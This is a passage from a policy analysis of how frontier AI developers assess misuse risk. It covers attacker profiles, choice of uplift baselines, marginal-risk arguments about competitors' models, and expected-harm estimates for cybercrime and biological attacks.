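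The survey covers published policies, so a company may have fuller profiles in its internal documents. Zhang also found that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no descriptions of attackers, although they cannot correct a mistake after release.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry association, found that most cybersecurity thresholds in frontier AI frameworks concern help for attackers with little skill. These thresholds generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may gain less from a model at first but could do the most damage.

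### A complete profile

Another of Zhang's examples is a small criminal group that wants quick money. The following test is based on this profile, with some figures added for illustration.

| Attribute | The group | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can build automated workflows around a model but cannot retrain it | Participants may connect the model to software tools and run it repeatedly, but may not fine-tune it |
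| Prior domain knowledge | Knows basic security concepts and can follow instructions | Participants have worked in IT but never in security |
| Organizational capacity | Five people with an informal leader | Teams of five who divide the work as they like |
| Operational infrastructure | Commercial hacking tools and rented servers, but no inside access | The same tools, a copy of a typical company network, and no passwords |
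| Financial capacity | $100,000, half of it for using the model | $50,000 of model use for each team |
| Time horizon | One week | One week, after a day of practice |
| Model access | An ordinary customer account | The hosted model with its safeguards switched on |

The profile also determines how many times evaluators should run the model. Suppose one attempt at the break-in costs $250 and takes four hours. The group could afford 200 attempts. If each of the five members kept one copy of the model running all week, they would have time for 210. With a month instead of a week, they could still afford only 200, so the extra time would help only with the work they do themselves.

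If the model succeeds in one attempt out of 200 on average, a group that makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. Testers who stopped after ten attempts would see no success 95% of the time. If they concluded that the model can't break in, they would clear a model that gives this group a better than even chance. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and that nobody notices the failures. A real company might detect the first few attempts and block the rest, so the testers should also decide whether anyone is defending the practice network.

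If the developer planned to publish the weights, the evaluators would have to give the teams a version of the model without refusals. They would also have to consider what the group could do with more than a week, since nobody could close its account.

The test for the graduate researcher would instead use trained scientists working alone over several months. Evaluators would focus on whether the model helps with planning, since the researcher already has most of the knowledge. A framework might describe both the researcher and the criminal group as "moderately capable", but evaluators would learn little about one attacker from the test for the other.

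### Many attackers, adaptation and secrecy

Many attackers can fit a single profile. If 1,000 people each had an independent 0.3% chance of carrying out an attack, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 95%, even though a test of any one of them would almost certainly fail. RAND makes the same point about its own estimates, which give the chance that a single operation succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how developers should weigh a little help for many novices against a lot of help for one attacker.

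The developer can answer this objection by writing several profiles and estimating how many people fit each. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that the same ability, such as automatically finding software flaws, may need separate profiles for a criminal organisation and a state. It also asks developers to consider how many malicious people exist and how willing they are to cause harm, which Zhang's taxonomy does not cover. Zhang does allow a profile to span a range of tiers, such as everyone with a month or less.

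A developer whose threat model covers a range of attackers needs to test at both ends of the range, and perhaps in the middle. Testing only the weakest attacker gives a reasonable lower bound on the others' chance of success, but not on their uplift. A skilled attacker may succeed more often than a novice and yet gain nothing from the model, because he could have managed without it. A model too limited to help a novice might still save an expert months of work.

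Attackers' capabilities also change. A group with money can hire the skill it lacks, and someone at the Basic tier can ask a model to write the software that an Advanced user would build. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends updating threat models regularly with evidence from real incidents. Zhang would have developers settle the attacker profile before each test and record it, with the date, in a registry, to stop them from using updates to explain away a bad result. They can revise the profile for the next test. This works for a hosted model, which the developer can test again. A developer cannot recall published weights, so before releasing them it should also test against attackers a tier or two above today's.

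A detailed profile might also help attackers, but they would learn little from reading that a developer worried about five people with $100,000, because they already know their own budget and skills. They could learn more from the test results, such as which tools were enough or which step the testers failed at. Developers can usually publish the tiers and keep those details confidential. Zhang's registry would leave out sensitive information, and Meta promises to explain what it redacts as far as it safely can. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers could share the most sensitive material only with national security authorities. Outsiders would then have to trust those authorities about that material, but they could still check whether the participants, budget and time in the test matched the attacker in the threat model.

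## Choosing what to compare the model with

Suppose novices complete a laboratory task in 20% of attempts with a new model's help. They would succeed in 5% with only an internet search engine, and in 18% with the best model that anyone can already download. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points over the search engine and 2 over the downloadable model. Both figures are correct, so a developer that did not choose a comparison before the trial can report whichever figure suits it.

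Marginal risk, too, depends on what the model is compared with. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) define it as a difference in risk relative to a baseline. Unlike uplift, marginal risk also depends on how many people attack and how much harm they do.

Developers like marginal risk partly because it is easier to estimate than total risk. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate total risk reliably, but researchers can often tell whether one tool helps more than another. The idea also has a history outside AI. Under a European transport principle, for example, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against a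 stable baseline and criteria set in advance, while AI developers have no shared baseline.

### A framework for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for judging whether open-weight models add to a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
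2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through the example of finding flaws in software. Attackers had long used automated tools for this, and defenders used similar tools and paid outsiders to report flaws. In early 2024, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open-weight models. That finding is old now, but the example still shows what evidence would be needed. Someone would have to show that attackers used these models to find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and that defenders could not keep up.

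The steps about defences are easy to skip. Email filters can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that writes better messages may not produce more victims. Other defences are already stretched, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found no evidence of marginal risk in four, including those on biological weapons and cyberattacks. One study, for instance, had shown that language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet. They concluded that the four studies did not by themselves show that open-weight models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

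The framework lets an analyst choose the baseline, which can be the world as it is or a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model only on the developer's servers. Comparing against a hosted model requires the analyst to find out how well its safeguards work, since users sometimes get around them.

### Six possible baselines

| Baseline | Question it answers | How it can protect a claim from refutation |
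|---|---|---|
| Internet search alone | Does the model help more than looking things up? | Almost any capable model does, so a claim of danger nearly always survives |
| Tools from a fixed year | How much has the risk grown since then? | Nobody can recreate that year, so a critic can always dispute the comparison |
| No generative AI | How much does AI as a whole help this attacker? | Attackers without AI become hard to find, so the estimate depends on old data |
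| The developer's previous model | Is this model riskier than the last one? | Each increase may be too small for a trial to detect |
| A competitor's model | Could attackers get the same help elsewhere? | The developer cannot fully test the competitor's model and safeguards |
| Open-weight models already available | What help would remain if companies switched off all their hosted models? | The developer can choose a comparison model that suits it |

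*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the riskiest models already available. A baseline without modern AI makes a new model look more dangerous. The paper found that developers did not consistently say which kind they used.

Under Amazon's 2025 framework, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, the test is whether a model provides uplift beyond "existing tools, such as internet search". It is unclear whether existing tools include other companies' models. If a trial found a large uplift over search but none over a rival's chatbot, Amazon could defend either the conclusion that its model provides uplift beyond existing tools or the conclusion that it doesn't. Search engines have also begun to answer questions with AI, so people who use only internet search may still be using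 a language model.

A **fixed-year baseline** makes results from different years comparable because the standard stays the same. But evaluators can't fully recreate the conditions of an earlier year, because they can take away today's tools but not what participants have learned from them. The choice of year also matters. A footnote in Anthropic's policy suggests comparing a model's help with novel weapons against "the best AI models as of 2023". OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so Anthropic's baseline includes a capable chatbot that a 2021 baseline would leave out.

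A fixed baseline can also stop being useful. Once models are clearly more helpful than anything available in 2021, every later model of similar ability will cross the threshold too. The developer may be right to keep its safeguards, but repeating the test will no longer affect that decision.

Researchers who build numerical models of risk often start from a baseline without generative AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then adds the effect of language models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for attacks ranging from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Unlike a baseline fixed to a particular year, this one allows other technology to improve, so the imagined attacker has today's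 laboratory equipment and hacking software.

A no-AI baseline is hard to establish because criminals now use AI too. Recent records of attacks no longer describe people working without it, and the internet has changed since the older records were made. The baseline also can't be used for scenarios in which people lose control of AI because, as the *Methodology* points out, there is no equivalent risk without AI.

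Evaluators can compare a new model with the developer's previous one, as the UK AI Security Institute did in 2024 with the upgraded and earlier versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This helps developers decide whether to repeat expensive tests. Under OpenAI's framework, a model derived from one that fell below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. But if evaluators misjudged the original model, the mistake carries over to judgments about its successors.

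A competitor's hosted model is an unreliable baseline because the competitor can change or withdraw it overnight, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it disabled Claude Fable 5 for every customer. A developer that had justified weaker safeguards by pointing to Fable 5 might have become the easiest source of help for attackers until Fable 5 returned.

Open-weight models are the easiest current models to compare with, because anybody can download them and run the same tests, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. The baseline is also unlikely to fall, because open-weight release is difficult or impossible to reverse, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

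However, an open-weight model changes little for an attacker who lacks the skill or hardware to run it. The developer must also prepare both models in the same way. If it removes refusals from the rival's model but not from its own, it will underestimate what its own model adds.

### How three developers word the comparison

OpenAI's High threshold for biology applies to a model that gives novices meaningful help compared with "tools available in 2021". Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework instead compared attackers who had its model with attackers who lacked generative AI. Only the second baseline rises as other tools improve. Suppose better laboratory kits raised novices' success rate without generative AI from 5% in 2021 to 12%. A model that raised it to 20% would be 15 points above the 2021 baseline but only 8 above the baseline without generative AI.

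Meta's first framework, from February 2025, based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. According to the definition that Williams and colleagues quote, a model reached the critical threshold only if the attack "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta and another company release equally dangerous models. An attacker could use either, so neither crosses the threshold. No test of how dangerous Meta's model is could change that while the other model remains available.

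In April 2026 Meta made "substantially contribute to" its main standard, meaning that the model is "a material factor" in the outcome. Part of the critical threshold still uses "uniquely enable". The new standard is better because a model can meet it even if another model is just as dangerous. But readers still need to know what the contribution is measured against, and Meta's framework suggests two different baselines. It covers only outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", but the control groups in its uplift studies may use existing AI models.

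With the figures from the start of this section, such a study would find an uplift of 2 points, although novices with the model do 15 points better than novices with no AI. Whether or not Meta called the model a material factor, nobody could use the framework to show that Meta was wrong.

### How small increases add up

Suppose 4% of novices succeed at a task without AI, and each of ten successive models raises the success rate by a tenth over the previous model's. The developer has promised to add safeguards if a model raises the rate by more than 50% over the baseline.

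| Release | Success rate | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 10% | 33% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 10% | 159% |

The developer never has to add safeguards if the baseline is the previous release, but must add them at the fifth release if the baseline is the rate without AI. By the tenth release, the success rate is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1¹⁰ = 2.59). Expected harm grows by the same factor if the number of attackers and the harm from each success stay the same.

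The moving baseline also makes the claim harder to test. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 4.4% at the usual significance level, but only about 250 in each group for the difference between 4% and 10.4%. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one could run honest trials for years and find no significant increase.

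The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this gradual growth "risk creep". *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can make its marginal risk as small as it likes by taking smaller steps. Twenty releases that each add just under 5% would add as much risk in total as the ten above. Risk also grows faster when more developers add to it. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the risk grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

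The arithmetic assumes that the increases multiply, which they may not. A model that is better at answering questions adds no risk if the attacker's remaining problem is getting materials. A serious objection to the whole argument is that the nine earlier models already exist by the tenth release, so withholding the tenth would prevent only the last increase. This is correct if the earlier models are open-weight. If the developer hosts them, it can still add safeguards to all of them or switch them off, so it should not treat their risk as fixed.

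Several developers can each make the same reply. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and a 90% chance that the first such AI would do so. The overall risk is 89%, but it would be 86% with only two developers, so each of the three could correctly say that it adds only about 3 percentage points. The figures are invented and the scenario is extreme, but the same thing can happen with misuse, where comparing two equally helpful models with each other makes both look harmless.

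### When a competitor releases a comparable model

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. The clearest clause is OpenAI's, which allows it to adjust its own requirements in a capability area if another company releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

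OpenAI therefore uses two baselines. It compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to decide whether the model counts as High, and it can also consider competitors' current models when deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

Anthropic used to have a similar clause. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic said it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

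Appendix A of version 3.4, which lists Anthropic's commitments related to competitors, contains no such permission. Two of the commitments concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One is the promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead. The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay development and deployment until it does. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

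Marginal risk also comes up elsewhere in the policy. Anthropic may decide to go ahead partly because other developers' systems pose risks anyway. If it does so when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get regulators to act. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. These rules require Anthropic to disclose its reasoning, but they do not specify how large the total risk could become before Anthropic would stop accepting it.

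A lack of information about competitors has opposite effects under the two policies. OpenAI leaves its safeguards unchanged if it cannot confirm what a competitor has done. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors does not apply if it cannot find strong evidence that they are safe, although it may still choose to delay. Anthropic acknowledges in Appendix A that it will often not know which situation it is in.

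Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model if its abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of less secure public models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) interprets that version as also letting the company justify deployment by comparing its marginal risk with competitors'.

#### The case for adjusting

Safeguards slow a release down and block some legitimate requests, and they may prevent very little harm if an attacker can get the same help from another company. A developer that keeps them anyway could lose customers to a less careful one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a standard fixed in, say, 2023 could handicap the developers who keep to it, and would not account for changes in the threat unrelated to AI.

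#### The case against

Williams and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitive but doubt that developers can show when it applies. A developer would have to show that the competitor's model has crossed the threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

It is difficult for a developer to assess a competitor's model and its safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold, and it would have known far less about anyone else's. A competitor may also keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders may not be able to infer them from the model's behavior. Commercial pressure gives the developer a reason to judge those safeguards to be weak.

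Even if a developer had perfect information about both models, the risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the competitor's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. The developer could test it by giving one group of testers both models and another group only the competitor's. The other conditions are harder to test. An attacker may simply use the best-known chatbot, and weakening its safeguards would then help him even if a more dangerous model were available elsewhere.

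Williams and colleagues also expect the practice to erode standards. One careless company could set the level for the others, or many small adjustments could accumulate unnoticed. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor slows this but does not stop it, because the minimum protection OpenAI has promised falls whenever the competitor's protection does. And if OpenAI judges each adjustment separately, ten acceptable ones can add up to an unacceptable total, as in the example of the ten releases.

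Some courts have rejected similar reasoning. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause his disease. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, yet some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues do mention one field, virus research, where people occasionally argue as AI developers do. If several laboratories already study a virus, another one may add little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, which limits the total risk.

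The case for adjusting is much stronger when the comparison is with an open-weight model. The developer can test it directly, attackers can keep it permanently, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. When the competitor's model is hosted, too much depends on facts that the developer cannot check and the competitor can change. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to make a similar distinction. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing comparisons with open models when a company decides how well to secure its own model, but find it unclear whether it also allows them for decisions about safeguards against misuse.

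### Reporting two baselines

A developer should report each result against a fixed baseline and a current one. The fixed baseline shows how far the risk has risen in total, and the current one shows how much this release would add. Before the test, the developer should also say which will govern the decision, because the two can disagree:

| Increase over the fixed baseline | Increase over the current baseline | What it suggests |
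|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The model adds little to this threat |
| Large | Large | The release itself would add much of the danger |
| Large | Small | The danger already exists, and withholding this model alone would prevent little of it |
| Small | Large | Something is wrong with the test, unless useful tools have disappeared since the fixed date |

Without a rule for the third row, a developer could pick the answer it prefers. For a hosted model, the fixed baseline should usually take precedence, because the developer can keep its safeguards in place whatever its competitors do. For a decision to publish weights, there is a stronger case for the current baseline, provided that it consists of open-weight models that the developer has tested in the same way as its own. Even then, the developer should cap the total increase over the fixed baseline.

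In the example from the start of this section, the success rates were 5% for internet search, 18% for the best open-weight model and 20% for the new model. The developer might have written down beforehand that it would put safeguards on a hosted model that exceeded search by 10 points, and that it would publish weights only if the model was within 3 points of the best open-weight model and no more than 20 points above search. The new model is 15 points above search, so the developer would add safeguards if it hosted the model. It could instead publish the weights, because the model is within both limits, at 2 points above the best open-weight model and 15 above search. If other developers followed with open-weight models at 22%, 24% and 26%, each would be within 3 points of the last, but the limit of 20 points above search would rule out the one at 26%.

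At that point, a developer that kept to its ceiling would withhold a model even though this would prevent only a small part of the risk. It would need another way to reduce the rest, such as helping defenders or pressing for rules that bind its competitors. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable, which they can do only if they have been measuring it.

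## Estimating harm from a measured capability

The same uplift can lead to different amounts of harm. Suppose a model raises the success rate of a common fraud from 5% to 20%. If criminals attempt the fraud 100,000 times a year and each success costs the victim $10,000, the model adds $150 million of harm a year. If the model has the same effect on an attack that is attempted once in ten years and does $20 billion of damage when it succeeds, it adds an average of $300 million of harm a year. A trial that measured only success rates would give the same result in both cases.

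A benchmark score is weak evidence of how much harm a model will cause, because it doesn't measure attackers' success. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that developers setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model, or society may have strengthened its defences.

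### The expected-harm model

Anterola and colleagues try to convert capability into harm. They divide misuse into pathways, each a kind of attack by a kind of attacker, and calculate the expected harm on each one:

> harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They do this with and without the AI model, and add up the differences:

> added harm = harm with the model − harm without it, summed over all pathways

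An exposure factor then adjusts the result for the form of release:

> added harm under a given release = exposure factor × added harm under public access

Public access here means a hosted model open to any customer, which has an exposure factor of 1. The factor is lower if the developer vets users, and it can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the weights.

AI can raise any of the first three terms, and the increases multiply. In the fraud example, only the success rate rose. If criminals also made twice as many attempts, the added harm would be $350 million instead of $150 million.

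### Chains of required steps

Many attacks require the attacker to complete several steps. The probability of completing the whole attack is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. If an attack has four steps with probabilities of 80%, 50%, 10% and 50%, the chance of completing all four is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2%.

| What the model changes | Chance of completing the attack |
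|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| Raises the first step from 80% to 100% | 2.5% |
| Raises the third step from 10% to 40% | 8% |
| Both | 10% |

A model that made the first step certain to succeed would get a perfect score on a test of that step but raise the attack's overall chance of success by only a quarter. A mediocre score on a test of the third step would indicate a much larger increase. The developer therefore learns most by testing the step at which attackers usually fail.

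An attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker can try more than one way to complete a step. If the third step had two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, an attacker who could try both would have a 19% chance of completing the step (1 − 0.9²). The chance of completing the whole attack would nearly double, to 3.8%.

### The estimate for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues start from a baseline estimate that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion in harm worldwide each year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined surveys of British and American victims with figures on security spending. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

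They divided the $500 billion among ten pathways and estimated what would happen if the public could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. For password phishing, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. They assumed that AI would lead to 20% more attempts and that 12% of these extra attempts would succeed, which adds $19.2 billion. The ten pathways together give the following totals:

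| Attackers | Baseline harm per year | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled criminals, mostly making high-volume attacks | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Organised groups attacking large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| The most capable groups and states | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use a benchmark of $1 billion in damage, the threshold for catastrophic risk under California's SB 53. Exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of public access to bring the estimated harm from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion. That percentage depends heavily on the baseline, and would be about 7% with a baseline of $100 billion and 0.7% with $1 trillion. The comparison is also loose, because SB 53 concerns damage from a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

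The exposure factors give these results for each form of release:

| Form of release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Close to 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

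The factor for vetted users varies because an unskilled criminal would rarely pass an identity check, while a state could pose as a legitimate customer. With these factors, only the last two forms of release stay below the benchmark. But nobody has measured the factors, so the 1.5% is a target for auditors. They would have to measure how many impostors pass identity checks, how often users get around the model's refusals, and how much misuse the developer's monitoring misses.

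### Measured inputs and the authors' own priors

Two of the inputs come from outside evidence. One is the $500 billion total, which is itself an estimate. The other is a 60% success rate for attacks on large companies, taken from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts.

The rest are priors from Anterola and colleagues, meaning their best guesses before anyone has collected suitable data. These priors include the division of the baseline among pathways, the number of extra attempts, the other success rates and the exposure factors. The researchers acknowledge this and advise against using the figures for release decisions without independent validation. They also chose the figures for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion. The large share of harm from less skilled criminals is therefore an assumption.

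Even the 60% is doubtful. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the same success rate by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps, and got 8.4%. They took those probabilities from a ransomware scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They leave the sevenfold difference as an open question.

The difference has little effect on the total, which would fall from $67.9 billion to $52.4 billion. With the other inputs fixed, the added harm is $49.9 billion plus $30 billion times the success rate on the network test. The estimate would have been $49.9 billion if the model had failed all ten attempts and $79.9 billion if it had succeeded every time. Both are far above $1 billion, so no result on this test could have changed the verdict on public access.

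This happens because most of the estimated harm comes from common crimes, and the calculation does not link the model's effect on those crimes to any test. The estimate for those crimes would be the same $49.65 billion for a much weaker model. To make this part of the estimate falsifiable, researchers would have to tie it to something measurable, such as how many more victims a fraudster reaches with the model's help. Anterola and colleagues propose triggering cyber safeguards on any reliable sign that a model can complete the whole simulated attack, and that trigger does not depend on the dollar figures.

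Two other choices have larger effects. The calculation counts only the extra attempts and assumes that existing attackers gain nothing from the model. If existing criminals, apart from the most capable groups and states, also reached the higher success rates, the added harm would be about $164 billion. The calculation also leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders. If that help cancelled 75% of the added harm from less skilled criminals, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

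### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues applied the same equations to biological weapons, measuring harm in deaths, but declined to produce a number. Records of past cyberattacks provide at least rough figures for attempts, success and damage, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost no such record. There have been almost no attempts, nobody has observed a complete attack succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts could supply estimates, but nobody could check them against outcomes.

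*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that the lack of attacks sets an upper bound on the risk so far. But this bound is loose. If attacks occurred once a decade on average, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 years, so 30 years without one would be good evidence of a lower rate. But if an attack could kill a million people, even a rate just below one per decade would mean almost 100,000 expected deaths a year.

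The tests are inadequate too. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that leading models do not already pass easily, that the research community has validated, and that covers an attack from planning to release. They found none that met all three criteria. Existing tests mostly cover knowledge and planning, where models already do well, but the main obstacles to an attack are physical materials and practical laboratory skill. As in the four-step example, a large improvement at an easy step may add little to the overall chance of success.

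Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on those obstacles for long, because laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are weakening them, and an attacker who fails at one route may find another. They most want expert estimates, with ranges, of how much AI helps at the hardest steps. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on this problem. Until such estimates exist, neither developers nor critics can use the model to show whether a release is safe or dangerous.

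### How expert estimates enter the calculation

The structure of these calculations comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, in which Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. In cybersecurity there are hundreds of combinations, so the researchers keep a small set of realistic and important ones.
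2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps they must complete, and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate all these quantities without AI, as a baseline.
4. Choose a measure of AI capability, usually a benchmark, for each quantity that AI might change.
5. Ask experts how the quantity would change at different levels of that capability.
6. Combine their answers into a range of possible values for the annual harm, with a probability for each.

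At the fifth step, the researchers might ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given benchmark task were the hardest that the group's AI model could reliably solve. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts answer alone, discuss their disagreements, and then revise their answers, but they don't have to agree. One scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

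The sixth step uses a *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the harm. Repeating this many times lets researchers make claims such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Anterola and colleagues have not yet done either of the last two steps for their cyber estimate, so it uses a single value for each input.

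In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI applied the method to nine scenarios. Nine human experts estimated AI's effects in one scenario, and SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of completing a step. Their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models. The language models predicted less total risk than the humans did, and with less uncertainty. SaferAI advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

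### Can such a model justify any decision?

With so many uncertain inputs, a developer could choose values that support the decision it already wants to make. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the subjectivity of risk estimates in this way, and that the numbers would give the result "an added veneer of plausibility".

The cyber estimate for releases to vetted users supports this. With the paper's values, the added harm is $0.32 billion, which is below the benchmark. But if the baseline is $1 trillion, the top of its interval, and existing criminals also benefit from the model, the added harm is about $1.6 billion. Neither change is unreasonable, and together they put the estimate above the benchmark.

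Public access is harder to justify because its estimated harm exceeds the benchmark across the whole baseline interval. With the central baseline, it would exceed the benchmark even if defenders cancelled all the added harm from less skilled criminals, because $18.25 billion would remain. To defend public access, a developer would have to claim that the added harm was less than a sixty-seventh of the central estimate and say which inputs were wrong.

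When a developer states its inputs, critics can challenge them one at a time, which they can't do with a phrase like "significant uplift". Murray and colleagues ran a small test of this by replacing three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario with false ones, rewriting the reasons to match, and sending the scenario to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. For one step, they had cut the probability of completion from 90% to 25%, and he replied that he didn't expect the step to be much of an obstacle. But he was only one reviewer, and they had warned him that some values might be false. The test suggests that an expert can spot large errors, but not that the original estimates were right.

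Challenging inputs one at a time also works only if each input has its own evidence. Suppose a critic shows that criminals make 40 million phishing attempts a year, not 80 million. Anterola and colleagues could double their estimate of the harm per success and still get $80 billion. They acknowledge this problem and want separate evidence for each pathway, so that if critics reject one, nobody can adjust another to compensate.

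Some errors are in the model's structure. Murray and colleagues do not model the link between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although a crime that becomes easier may attract more criminals. If both doubled, the harm would quadruple, and a critic who checked only the individual values would miss this. A scenario that the researchers did not think of is harder still to challenge, because it appears nowhere in the model and its harm is therefore counted as zero. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify most failures in advance, whereas a general-purpose AI system has too many possible uses for anyone to do the same.

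Researchers can also test the model's predictions. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage doesn't change, something in it is probably wrong. A smaller error would be hard to detect because AI models and patterns of crime both change quickly. Murray and colleagues therefore hope to predict the results of uplift trials before they take place, which would test part of the model under more controlled conditions.

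A developer can make its risk estimate harder to manipulate by setting the inputs before it tests the AI model and by publishing which changes would reverse its decision. Koessler and colleagues also suggest having different people estimate different steps, so that no one can easily manipulate the total. Even then, they would not base a release decision on the total alone while risk estimates remain so unreliable. They recommend using it mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which developers can compare with test results more reliably.

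## Setting the threshold and the response before the result

Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A developer first decides how much harm is acceptable, then uses its threat model to work out what level of capability would cause more harm than that.

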